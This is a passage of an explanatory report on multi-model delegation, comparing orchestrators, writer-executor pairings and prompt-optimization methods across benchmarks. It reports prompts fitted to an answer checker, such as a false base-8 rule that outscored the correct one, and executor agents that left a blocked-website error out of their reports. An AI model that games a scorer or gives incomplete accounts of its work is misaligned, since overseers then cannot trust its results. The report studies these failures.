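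The seven executors, or "workers", were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four weaker open models, counting one model twice because it was used with and without extended reasoning. The Conductor's prompt identified the workers only by number, so the Conductor had to learn their strengths from results. The basic Conductor doesn't see the workers' answers. A later version receives the final answer and may write a second plan, which makes it an orchestrator in this report's sense.

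The training used 960 problems with checkable answers. A plan earned 0 if the program couldn't read the three lists, 0.5 if it could but the final answer was wrong, and 1 if the answer was right. For each question the Conductor wrote 64 plans, and GRPO compared each plan's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Plans of that kind become more likely when *A* is positive and less likely when it is negative. If 16 of the 64 plans led to correct answers and the other 48 led to readable but wrong ones, *A* would be about +1.7 for the first group and about −0.6 for the second. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a sound plan that a worker carried out badly gets the same 0.5 as a misleading one.

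During training, the workers could write at most 4,096 tokens each and did as little internal reasoning as their settings allowed. Under the same limits, the Conductor averaged 72.4% on new questions from the four benchmarks it had trained on. The best single worker, Gemini, averaged 64.1%. With five times the token allowance, Gemini averaged 67.6%, which is the fairer comparison because the Conductor's plans could have up to five steps. Without the limits, the Conductor's lead was small. It averaged 77.3% across seven benchmarks, against 74.8% for GPT-5 alone, and scored 83.9% against GPT-5's 82.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

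To find out where the gain came from, Nielsen and colleagues retrained the Conductor with parts of its design changed. The table gives accuracy under the token limits.

| Version | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Conductor | 89.3 | 93.1 | 42.6 | 64.3 |
| Every worker told only to solve the user's question | 88.5 | 92.8 | 42.0 | 58.6 |
| No example plans in the Conductor's prompt | 82.0 | 92.7 | 41.5 | 54.9 |
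| Finer control over which answers each worker sees | 88.7 | 93.6 | 42.3 | 61.2 |

Removing the written briefs (second row) lowered the average by only 1.9 points, leaving it 6.3 above the best single worker at the same token limit. Most of the Conductor's lead therefore came from choosing the workers and arranging the steps. The briefs made a clear difference only on LiveCodeBench, where problems come with many constraints and formatting rules. Another test, without the token limits, supports this. On three benchmarks, GPT-5 alone averaged 68.6%, a Conductor that could use only GPT-5 averaged 69.8%, and one with the full pool averaged 72.9%.

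Larger models without training for the Conductor's role did worse in it. With the three strongest workers, GPT-5 averaged 70.0% and Gemini 71.6% on four benchmarks, against 75.6% for the trained 7B Conductor. With all seven workers, GPT-5 fell to 60.0%. It sometimes assigned the final check to a weak model, which then broke the answer's format. The comparison may be unfair, because if the workers were also identified only by number to the larger models, those models had little basis for choosing between them, whereas the Conductor had learned from thousands of graded plans.

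A 3B Conductor learned to choose the same workers as the 7B one but scored lower on LiveCodeBench. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the lower score to its poorer briefs. In one plan for a mathematics problem, it told the first worker to give the answer without explanations and the second to verify it. The user had asked for a bare final answer, and the 3B model passed that requirement on to a step that needed the reasoning.

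A small model can thus direct much larger ones, but the experiment doesn't show that it understands the problems better than they do. The first worker receives the user's question along with its brief, so it can often succeed even when the brief is poor, which means that *r* in the two-stage formula is well above zero. Some plans even asked Gemini, a stronger model, to work out the subtasks for the others.

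### Prompts fitted to the examples

The highest score among many candidates overstates how good that candidate is. Suppose a search produces 20 sorting rules that each label 80% of complaints correctly and make independent mistakes. If the company tests them all on ten complaints, there is a 90% chance that at least one rule gets all ten right.

Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for the apparent gain when no candidate is really better than the starting prompt:

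expected gain from luck ≈ (*σ* / √*n*) · √(2 ln *k*)

Here *n* is the number of examples used for selection, *k* is the number of candidates, and *σ* is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference in score between a candidate and the starting prompt. For GEPA on HotpotQA, with *σ* = 0.181, *n* = 100 and *k* = 9, luck alone could produce a gain of 3.8 points. The researchers applied the formula to GEPA and to SkillOpt, which edits a file of standing instructions and accepts an edit only if the selection score rises. The results below are for DeepSeek, in points.

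| Search | Gain that luck could produce | Gain on selection examples | Change on test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 3.8 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 7.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 8.3 | 6.0 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3.4 | 6.0 | +4.4 |

Only the last gain exceeded what luck could produce, and it was the only substantial one to hold up. Exceeding the formula's threshold doesn't guarantee that a gain will hold up, though. With Qwen, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on its selection examples for HotpotQA and then lost 3.2 points on the test.

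Other experiments found smaller but similar gaps. Yang and colleagues reported that OPRO's accuracy on its training examples was often 5 to 20 points above its test accuracy. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 searches that changed the prompt gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 on the test. Three of the 12 that improved on validation got worse on the test. Very small selection sets can also hide real differences between prompts. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by ten answers on a test of 120.

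The overfitting is sometimes visible in the prompt. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA in two phases on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents working at a computer's command line. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, and most of the added text was lessons named after individual tasks. It appeared to contain details copied from the first phase's tasks, and performance on later tasks suffered. *TextReg* (2026) describes a related problem in which a prompt full of narrow rules may do well on new examples from the same source but fail on harder or slightly different ones, so an ordinary test can miss it.

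Direct copying seems to be less common. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* searched 19 prompts for eight-word sequences from the benchmark and found none in 16 of them. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) also offers evidence against severe overfitting. After ten passes over 30 training examples, accuracy on those examples was about the same as after the first pass. When the researchers made the labels consistently wrong, the search didn't learn the wrong answers either. The method tested revised prompts in response to errors, and it may have failed to fit even the training examples as much because it optimizes poorly as because it resists overfitting.

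One remedy is to shorten the prompt. The method in *No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rejects any revision that doesn't improve the validation score. After five rejections in a row, a model condenses the prompt by merging repeated rules and replacing specific cases with general guidance. On five difficult reasoning tasks, this method averaged 94.1%, compared with 89.4% for the best earlier method. However, for every method, the paper tested several of the prompts with the highest validation scores and reported the best test result, so the test set was used to select the prompt. The agent in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* also began to simplify its prompts, after noting that additions specific to one area of mathematics helped in training but hurt in validation. Its final prompt scored 52.0% on AIME, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score, a difference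 of four answers out of 150.

### Prompts fitted to the scorer

A separate test set can reveal that a prompt fits only the training examples, but not that it exploits the scoring method, because the test is scored the same way. Part of GEPA's gain on MATH-500 came from formatting answers to suit the answer checker. Its prompt for DeepSeek required exact values instead of decimals and a particular way of writing multiple-choice answers, so some answers that had nearly matched the reference now matched it exactly. This is a real improvement for a user whose software needs that format, but it is weak evidence of better mathematical ability.

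Ye and colleagues found a clearer case. They gave PE2 examples of addition in base 8, where 5 + 6 is written 13, without mentioning the base. PE2 wrote a false rule: add the numbers as usual, then add 2 if both numbers are below 50, or 22 otherwise. The rule gives the right result for 5 + 6 and for 75 + 7, but it makes 1 + 2 equal 5. It still scored 37% on the test questions. A prompt that correctly asked for base-8 addition scored 17%, or 28% after PE2 had improved it, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring prompt would keep the false rule.

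Conversely, a faithful prompt can lower accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA with the score inverted, so that it looked for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail without contradicting the task or leaving out any necessary information. The winning prompt described the job correctly but added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies with the words "final answer" instead of an actual answer. This prompt was faithful by the definition used here, while the unfaithful base-8 rule scored higher than the correct instruction for its task.

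Prompts that score well may also fail to serve the purpose of the search. *P^2O* (2026) used GEPA's prompts to help a model solve hard problems during training, so that it could later solve them without the prompts. Prompts from a stronger model scored 24.4% on the hard problems, against 16.2% for prompts the model had written for itself, but less of their benefit carried over to the trained model. The researchers attribute this to the stronger model's prompts relying on reasoning that the model being trained couldn't yet produce by itself.

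None of these methods can find an intention that the examples don't reflect. Suppose the employee labels ten complaints by the department at fault, and in all ten the customer happens to blame that department. A rule based on blame and a rule based on fault would both score ten out of ten, so no amount of searching could show which one the employee meant. Adding a complaint from a customer who blames the courier for a parcel that the warehouse sent out late would separate the two rules, but someone has to realise that blame and fault can differ and label that complaint as the employee intended.

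## Experiments that change which model writes and which executes

The same model can write the prompt and execute it. In an experiment that tried every pairing of four models in five domains, same-model pairs and mixed pairs had the same average accuracy. But accuracy varied widely among the mixed pairs, so a developer who combines two good models without testing them together can get a far worse result than either model gives when it fills both roles.

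### One executor, several writers

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, kept the executor fixed and changed only the source of its plan. The executor was Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, running inside Claude Code. Claude Code normally calls Anthropic's own models, so the researchers built a layer that redirects its requests to another model. They tested the executor on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects, with one attempt at each.

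In the first condition, the executor received only the issue description. In the second, it wrote a plan of up to eight steps without changing any code, then received that plan with an instruction to follow it. This condition is close to a pipeline in which the same model writes and executes. In the third condition, a different model wrote the plan.

| Source of the plan | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
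| No plan | 42.8% |
| The executor itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% and 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% and 57.8% |

Each Claude model has two scores because the researchers ran it twice. In one run, the named model handled every planning call. In the other, Claude Code could give minor jobs, such as finding files, to a lighter model.

Sonnet's plans added 15 points over the condition without a plan, which also had no planning phase. That phase allowed up to 500 turns of exploring the code, and the executor gained 5.4 points when it used the same allowance to write its own plans. Sonnet's plans added another 9.6 points, which is the fairer measure of how much better writing helped.

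The executor gained less from planning for itself in other settings. The gain was 1.4 points in OpenCode, another coding program, and 1.8 in a minimal one called mini-swe-agent. Two other open models, each tested in Claude Code and OpenCode, gained between 1.8 and 2.4 points. Planning helped in all seven comparisons, so the effect is probably real, but a developer should expect a gain of about two points rather than five.

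Sonnet's plans worked better than Opus's, although Opus is generally the more capable model. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus may have written plans that assume more reasoning than a 30B executor can manage, or that Claude Code suits Sonnet's style. They conclude that a good fit between writer and executor matters more than the writer's ability. The evidence for this is thin, because Sonnet's lead was 9 to 18 issues out of 500 and the two Opus runs differed from each other by 9. A larger difference in the table counts against their conclusion, since both Claude models wrote much more useful plans than the executor did.

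Training can close most of the gap. The researchers collected 576 runs in which GLM-4.7, another open model, planned and then resolved an issue, and they trained the executor on those runs. The executor then resolved 52.8% of the test issues without a plan and 55.8% with its own plans, two points short of its score with Sonnet's plans. Training on only the planning part of the runs gave 53.8% without a plan and 53.2% with one, so the model apparently needed examples of following a plan before its own plans became useful. The researchers did not train a comparison model on execution alone, so some of the improvement may come from practice on similar tasks.

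### Every pairing of four models

*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) varied both the writer and the executor. Its benchmark, AgentCARD, tests all 16 writer-executor pairings of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1, including each model paired with itself. The five domains are general tool use, queries to a medical records system, questions about financial documents, olympiad mathematics with Python, and software issues. The writer has to name the exact tool and arguments for each step and leave no choices to the executor, which then carries out the plan alone.

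The table shows the percentage of software issues each pair of models resolved, with same-model pairs in bold. The margins of error are two to three points.

| Writer | GPT-5.4 executes | Claude executes | MiniMax executes | GLM executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | **68.2** | 71.6 | 76.2 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7 | **66.4** | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 48.1 | 49.1 | **20.2** | 52.0 |
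| GLM-5.1 | 60.0 | 65.8 | 54.7 | **68.0** |

Across all five domains, the 20 results for same-model pairs and the 60 for mixed pairs both average 63.2%. Within each group, every model fills each role equally often, so differences in general ability don't distort the comparison. If models usually understood their own plans best, the same-model average would be higher. The same-model average is 5.5 points higher on financial questions but 5.1 points lower on mathematics.

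Mixing models could still help or hurt. Of the 60 results from mixed pairs, 12 were better than those of both corresponding same-model pairs, 19 were worse than both, and the rest fell in between or tied. A mixed pair had the highest score in general tool use and software. In the other three domains, a same-model pair came first or tied for first.

Jiang and colleagues measure the benefit of mixing with a "synergy" score that takes cost into account. Let *p* be the writer and *q* the executor. Instead of using the mixed pair, a company could spend the same money by sending some tasks to *p* in both roles and the rest to *q* in both roles. The share going to *q* is

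*w* = (cost(*p*, *q*) − cost(*p*, *p*)) / (cost(*q*, *q*) − cost(*p*, *p*))

limited to values between 0 and 1. The baseline is the accuracy of that split, and the synergy is what the mixed pair achieves beyond it:

synergy = acc(*p*, *q*) − [(1 − *w*)·acc(*p*, *p*) + *w*·acc(*q*, *q*)]

Synergy was highest on software issues when GPT-5.4 wrote and MiniMax executed. That pair resolved 76.2% of the issues. Its cost was three-quarters of the way from the GPT pair's to the MiniMax pair's, so *w* is 0.75. The baseline is therefore 0.25 × 68.2 + 0.75 × 20.2 = 32.2, and the synergy is 76.2 − 32.2 = +44.0.

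Most of this figure comes from the low baseline. MiniMax resolved between 54.7% and 76.2% of the issues when it carried out the other models' plans, but only 20.2% when it carried out its own. A company with access to all four models would not use MiniMax as both planner and executor for three-quarters of its work. Compared with the best result available from any of the four same-model pairs at the same cost, the synergy falls to +8.0. The highest values in other domains also shrink, from 27.8 to 6.7 in general tool use, from 16.7 to 9.4 in mathematics and from 12.4 to 2.2 in medical queries.

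The lowest synergy was −36.0, also on software issues, with Claude writing and GLM executing. Claude and GLM each resolved at least 66% of the issues when it filled both roles itself. The rate was 32.0% when Claude wrote for GLM and 65.8% when GLM wrote for Claude. The reverse of the +44 pair is MiniMax writing for GPT-5.4, which scored −8.1, although the paper's introduction describes the −36.0 pair as the reverse.

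The explanation Jiang and colleagues give for such differences, each model's strength in a particular role, is incomplete. Claude's plans worked for Claude and fairly well for MiniMax, but GPT-5.4 and GLM resolved only about 32% of the issues with them, even though both execute their own plans well. Something about how particular models write and read plans must also matter, but the accuracy figures don't show what it is.

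### Which role limits accuracy

A developer who can afford one better model needs to know whether to use it as the writer or the executor. Jiang and colleagues test all four combinations of a weaker and a stronger model in these roles. For each role, they measure the gain from upgrading to the stronger model, first with the weaker model in the other role and then with the stronger one. The average of these two gains is the role's Shapley value.

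On medical queries, the small open model Qwen3.5-4B scored 60.0% when it both wrote and executed the prompts. Using the larger Qwen3.5-27B as the writer raised the score to 88.0%, a gain of 28 points. When the larger model was already the executor, the same change raised the score from 62.0% to 92.0%, a gain of 30. On average, the larger writer added 29 points and the larger executor added 3.

| Domain | Better writer (open models) | Better executor (open models) | Better writer (MiniMax to GLM) | Better executor (MiniMax to GLM) |
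|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical queries | +29.0 | +3.0 | +11.7 | +5.0 |
| Software issues | +20.0 | −0.5 | +25.3 | +22.6 |
| General tool use | −1.5 | +12.6 | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics | −3.1 | +28.1 | 0.0 | +3.1 |
| Financial questions | −5.7 | +34.3 | 0.0 | +6.0 |

The open models were the two Qwen models, except in general tool use and mathematics, where they were two sizes of GPT-OSS. Jiang and colleagues relate the pattern to the work in each domain. A medical query depends on choosing the right request to the records system, which the plan determines. Financial questions, mathematics and general tool use require long sequences of searching, reading and calculating, which the executor carries out. The differences between MiniMax and GLM in those three domains are small enough to be mostly noise, but they are in the same direction as those between the open models.

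Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PEAR*, seem to have reached a different conclusion. They tested pairs of models from the same company on 84 office tasks in banking, team chat, travel booking, and email and calendars, and found that a weak writer hurt performance more than a weak executor. GPT-5 writing for the much smaller GPT-5-nano completed 72.3% of the tasks, while GPT-5-nano writing for the larger GPT-5-mini completed 48.7%.

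The Shapley calculation gives a similar result on these scores. Replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini adds 17.8 points in the writer's role but subtracts 5.3 in the executor's. The drop is partly because GPT-5-nano carried out its own plans better than GPT-5-mini carried them out, completing 57.7% of the tasks. The contrast is weaker for Google's models. Moving from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Flash adds 20.9 points in the writer's role and 13.9 in the executor's, so with these models a weak executor lowered scores considerably, as a weak writer did.

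The two studies' results probably differ because their writer models do different jobs. In AgentCARD, the writer produces one plan and the executor handles everything after that, including failed tool calls. In PEAR, the writer inspects the state of the accounts and calendars, gives the executor a task, checks the result and plans again. As an orchestrator, it makes many decisions that AgentCARD leaves to the executor.

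A test of memory by Dong and colleagues supports this explanation. With GPT-5 writing for GPT-5-mini, the pair completed 69.5% of tasks when neither model could see the earlier steps, 86.6% when only the writer could, and 85.2% when each model had its own record. The executor could do its part without knowing the history because the writer kept track of it. PEAR's tasks also resemble AgentCARD's medical queries, where success depends mostly on sending the right request to the right system. AgentCARD found the writer more important for those queries too.

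### Whether a model's own prompts suit it best

Jiang and colleagues tested four models as executors in five domains, giving each executor plans from all four models. The executor's own plan was best or tied for best in nine of the 20 combinations of executor and domain, compared with about five expected by chance, and worst in four. GPT-5.4 and GLM each did best with their own plans in three domains, and MiniMax only on financial questions. Models seem to do best with their own plans somewhat more often than chance would predict, but not when they plan badly for the task.

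Those plans were for a single use. Researchers can also tune a reusable prompt for one model and then give it unchanged to another. GEPA's prompts kept much of their benefit when moved this way, but two larger tests in 2026 had mixed results.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) applied six search methods, including GEPA, to prompts for solving chess puzzles. It then tested the best prompt for each of seven models on the other models, using 559 test puzzles. Of the 49 transfers, 31 raised the other model's accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. One prompt helped all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. It was tuned for Jev 1.13, a weak system that can only choose from a list of legal moves. With this prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.6% of the puzzles, compared with an average of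 16.3% when the best search method tuned prompts for DeepSeek itself.

By contrast, the prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered the accuracy of five of the other seven. The winning prompts for that model consisted mostly of worked examples, with a little advice about chess. A large gain on one model is therefore weak evidence that a prompt will work on others. Lesort and colleagues chose the prompts by their scores on the test puzzles, which inflates the gains on the models they were tuned for.

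*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA to tune a prompt for each of 11 models, then gave every prompt to every other model. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither, on 400 examples from one difficult dataset. On average, another model's prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4 points compared with the original untuned prompt, and about 90% of answers stayed the same. One model's prompt could help a second model even when the second model's prompt hurt the first.

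The starting prompts may explain why transfer usually helped in chess but usually didn't in the passage task. The chess prompt began as a single sentence asking for the best move, so almost any sensible advice could improve it. The passage prompt already had specific instructions, so the changes left to make were mainly corrections for one model's particular failures. In the chess experiment, a third model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, proposed the new instructions for all the others. The experiment therefore tests whether a prompt fits the model it was tuned on, and gives little evidence about whether models write good prompts for themselves.

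An experiment on shortening prompts shows one way a prompt can come to depend on a particular model. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, started with a 1,749-character prompt containing worked examples of turning a request for a program into logical statements. A search deleted pieces of the prompt, keeping each deletion only if the model still gave the same output on two test requests. The researchers did this for six open models, then swapped the shortened prompts between models.

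With the models' random variation turned off, 22 of the 30 exchanges gave usable output, and those 22 reproduced 78% of the expected content on average. Prompts that kept more text worked better on other models. Gemma 2 9B's prompt, at about 90 tokens, reached 96.7% on the other five models, while Llama 3.3 70B's, which had shrunk to about 29 tokens, reached only about half that. Qwen2.5 32B's prompt, at about 63 tokens, worked only on Qwen2.5 32B itself. A second search for the same model left a longer prompt of about 97 tokens, which the other models could use with 93.4% accuracy.

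This suggests that same-model pairs have an advantage when briefs are terse, because the executor can fill gaps the way the writer expects. In the complaints example, a copy of the writer may understand "sort by cause, usual labels" as intended, while another model needs the labels spelled out. But Qwen2.5 72B scored only 90.8% with the prompt shortened for itself, compared with 100% with those from three other models. The experiment used a single original prompt, so its token counts shouldn't serve as a general guide.

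### Mistakes that writer and executor share

The habits that help a copy of the writer understand a terse brief also make it less likely to notice the writer's mistakes. If the writer wrongly takes "cause" to mean what the customer blames, a copy that can see the employee's request may well misread it the same way. In the two-stage formula, this makes *r* lower than it would be with an executor that reads the request differently. For the same reason, a copy is likely to make a weak gate.

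Using a different model has limited benefit, because different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one widely used set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so pairing two leading models may provide little independence.

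Chlenski and colleagues more recently measured how similar models are in their confidence, rather than in their errors. They asked 11 models yes-or-no questions about short passages and compared how strongly each leaned towards yes. The squared correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, had a median of 0.72 across pairs of models. It was 0.84 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 0.85 between GPT-4o and another company's model, Llama 3.3 70B. Some of this agreement only reflects both models getting the answer right. But the median was still 0.50 among questions whose correct answer was yes and 0.41 among those whose correct answer was no, so models tended to lean the wrong way, or to be unsure, on the same questions.

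Chlenski and colleagues also deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much each deletion changed a model's leaning. Pairs of models agreed less about these effects, with a median of 0.45. When the writer and executor are different models, a brief that includes only the sentences the writer relied on may therefore omit some that the executor would have used.

Jiang and colleagues also tested shared mistakes more directly by adding a checker between the writer and the executor in the general tool-use domain. The checker looked for missing parts in the plan, steps the executor couldn't carry out, and steps that depended on results no earlier step produced. The writer could then revise the plan up to twice. MiniMax was the executor throughout.

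| Writer | No checker | Checked by the same model | Checked by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% (GPT-5.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 80.4% | 75.3% (GLM-5.1) |

GPT-5.4 gained no accuracy from checking its own plans, and GLM gained 4.6 points, which is not far outside the margin of error. Accuracy rose by 13.9 points when GPT-5.4 checked GLM's plans, but fell by 5.1 when GLM checked GPT-5.4's. The two models' mistakes differ by the same amount whichever one checks, so a useful checker must be good at the task as well as make different mistakes. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a checker is worth its cost only if it would have written a better plan itself. GPT-5.4 would have done so on these tasks, though GLM's plans with GPT-5.4's corrections did at least as well as GPT-5.4's own plans. They also cost $0.039 per task, compared with $0.070 when GPT-5.4 both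 wrote and checked the plans.

Adding a checker improved accuracy little on average when the same model filled all three roles. Accuracy fell from 72.4% to 71.6% with GLM and from 70.7% to 68.7% with GPT-5.4, but rose from 68.5% to 72.4% with MiniMax.

### Choosing a pair

If cost doesn't matter and there is no time for testing, it is safer to use the model that does best on the task in both roles. Only a fifth of AgentCARD's results from mixed pairs beat the better of the two models working in both roles. A same-model pair is also easier to justify when briefs are short, when the model has been trained to plan and then follow its own plans, and when delegation is meant to save context, as in SearchSwarm's web research. The developer may give up a little accuracy. Nielsen and colleagues' Conductor scored about three points lower with GPT-5 as its only worker than with its full pool.

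A stronger writer makes sense when one early decision largely determines the outcome, or when the executor is much weaker than the models available for writing, as in the experiment with Sonnet's plans. Upgrading the writer also costs less than upgrading the executor. In AgentCARD, the executor typically cost about six times as much per task as the writer, because it rereads the growing record of tool results at every step. On financial questions with MiniMax writing and GLM executing, the writer produced 634 tokens per task and the executor read about 239,000. At a six-to-one cost ratio, doubling the price of the writer's model raises the total cost by a seventh, while doubling the price of the executor's model raises it by six-sevenths.

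A cheap executor can save a lot of money when it is good enough. On the mathematics problems, Claude writing prompts for the open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 80.6% at $0.108 per task, compared with 80.2% at $1.283 when Claude filled both roles.

For long searches and calculations, a better executor helps more than a better writer, and the writer can be small. On financial questions, Qwen3.5-4B writing for Qwen3.5-27B scored 60.0%, compared with 57.3% when the larger model did both jobs, a difference within the margin of error. The writer's strength matters more when it sees each result and plans again, as in PEAR.

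None of these rules would have predicted that Claude's plans would fail with GLM, so a mixed pair needs a trial on the actual task, though a modest one may be enough. Jiang and colleagues chose the best pair on a random half of each domain's tasks and tested it on the other half, repeating this with five different splits. In four of the five domains, the pair chosen most often was the best on the full set, and in the fifth it came second. They expect new models to change the rankings, but think the findings about which role limits performance in each domain may last longer.

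## Experiments that compare delegation with one model doing the whole task

Even the best of several writer-executor pairs may do worse than a single model that does the whole task with the same tools. Results vary across experiments that include this comparison. Using an orchestrator and executors lowered accuracy when models looked up facts newer than their training data, raised it by four-fifths on financial research, and halved it in a crafting game. Most of this variation comes from the tasks, though the experiments also used different budgets and baselines.

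### Looking up facts alone or through executors

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that ought to suit delegation. Each request is for several independent facts, such as the release years of five books. An orchestrator can give each book to a separate executor, which keeps the web pages the executors read out of the orchestrator's context.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, always with the same model in both roles. The four datasets covered the release years of books, the ages at which Nobel laureates received the prize, countries' economic growth rates, and the launch years of award-winning products. Each dataset had one part from before the models' knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends, and one from after it. For instance, the older books came out between 2014 and 2019,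 and the newer ones in 2026.

| Set-up | Who searches the web | Accuracy before the cutoff | Accuracy after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | Nobody | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | The model that answers the user | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | Executors, for items the orchestrator chooses to delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | Executors, for every item | 77% | 66% |

Forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 of the 32 comparisons (four models, four datasets and two periods), better in 10 and equally well in one. If delegation made no difference and the comparisons were independent, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 7% of the time, so the count alone is only moderate evidence. The drop after the cutoff is stronger evidence, but it is uneven. With forced delegation, GPT-5 fell from 91% to 60% on new books and from 89% to 35% on new growth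 rates, and these two results account for more than half of the nine-point average gap. Qwen, the weakest of the four when working alone, did better with forced delegation in six of its eight comparisons.

A shortage of searches can't explain the losses. For five books, the single agent could make 10 searches and open 15 pages. The orchestrator could start 10 executors, each with two searches and three pages, so the pipeline had twice the allowance.

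Letting the orchestrator choose what to delegate didn't help either. Orchestrators answered 21% of items from memory, sometimes wrongly. In one case gpt-oss-120b dated a 2018 novel to 2021 and named the wrong author, but it found the right year when it had to delegate.

### How a book became a song

One request included the title "The Night We Met", a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, so it couldn't cover the novel, but it did cover a song with the same title by the band Lord Huron. As orchestrator, GPT-5 wrote a brief requesting the song's release year. The executor, a separate call to GPT-5, returned 2015, which was right for the song but gave the user a date eleven years too early for the book.

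In terms of the two-stage formula, the brief was unfaithful and the executor followed it exactly. A test of the executor alone would count this as a success, and the error shows up only in end-to-end accuracy. The executor had little chance of correcting the error because it received neither the user's request nor the other titles on the list.

The request was partly to blame. It apparently listed titles without saying they were books, since Stojanovska and colleagues count the word "book" or "novel" in a brief as an added detail. But GPT-5 scored 91% on the new books when it worked alone, so a model that could see the request and the search results together could usually handle the ambiguity.

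GPT-5 added such details to its briefs all the time, and for familiar books they were usually right. Under forced delegation, the type of work it named was correct 93% of the time for books from before the cutoff and 6% of the time for later ones. When it named an author, the name was correct 95% of the time for the earlier books and never for the later ones. The single agent also put guesses into its first search query, but the type of work it named for new books was correct 63% of the time, and it could drop a bad guess once the search results contradicted it. The orchestrator's standing instructions told it to make each subproblem "self-contained", which may have encouraged it to identify works it didn't know.

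An executor can also follow a bad brief despite the evidence. In its brief, GPT-5 treated *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, as a film. The novel appeared three times in the executor's search results, but the executor still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator passed that year on to the user.

### What the orchestrator doesn't learn

Information also gets lost when the executor reports back to the orchestrator. In one case, an orchestrator sent its executor to get growth rates from the World Bank's website, which blocks automated visitors. The executor's report left out the block, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed in the same way. A single agent receives the error message directly and can try another source.

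Across all the datasets, when a website refused a page visit, the single agent got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. These gaps are wider than the overall ones, which suggests that unreported refusals cause some of the loss in accuracy under delegation. The gaps don't measure the size of that effect, because refusals were especially common when GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b looked up growth rates, and GPT-5 did badly with delegation on the newer growth rates.

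Orchestrators also sometimes judge a correct answer to be wrong. For example, an executor running on gpt-oss-120b correctly dated the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but the orchestrator had the year as 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." This happened to 0.3% of correct answers before the cutoff and 0.2% after it. More often, orchestrators ignored a correct answer and sent out the same item again (6.4% before the cutoff and 8.8% after it), which mostly wastes calls.

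Delegation also made searching less efficient, at least for GPT-5. Among its follow-up searches on the same item, the share that only reworded the previous search rose from 8% when it worked alone to 19% under delegation. Orchestrators also occasionally put several items into one brief, despite instructions to split the request into atomic parts. This was most common for gpt-oss-120b under optional delegation, at 4.5% of briefs.

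### Instructions that changed little

Stojanovska and colleagues tried to fix two of these problems by changing the models' standing instructions. When they told models not to repeat equivalent searches, the share of repeats fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen but rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5.

They also told executors to report every page they couldn't open. On the new growth rates, GPT-5's accuracy under forced delegation rose from 35% to 44%, still less than half of the 89% it achieved alone. With gpt-oss-120b, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 73% to 64%.

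A ban on added details would remove useful ones too, such as the name of *Sebring*'s author, Kristen Ashley, which helped an executor find the right book. A rule to accept whatever executors return would let their mistakes through. Sending the orchestrator the executor's full record would restore the missing information but use up the context space that delegation is supposed to save.

Neither remedy gave executors the user's original request, which Nielsen and colleagues' Conductor passes on with its first brief. Copying a list of five titles into each brief would add little text. It might not have prevented the error with "The Night We Met", since the request didn't mention books, but it would have shown the executor that the orchestrator, not the user, had added the word "song".

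### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

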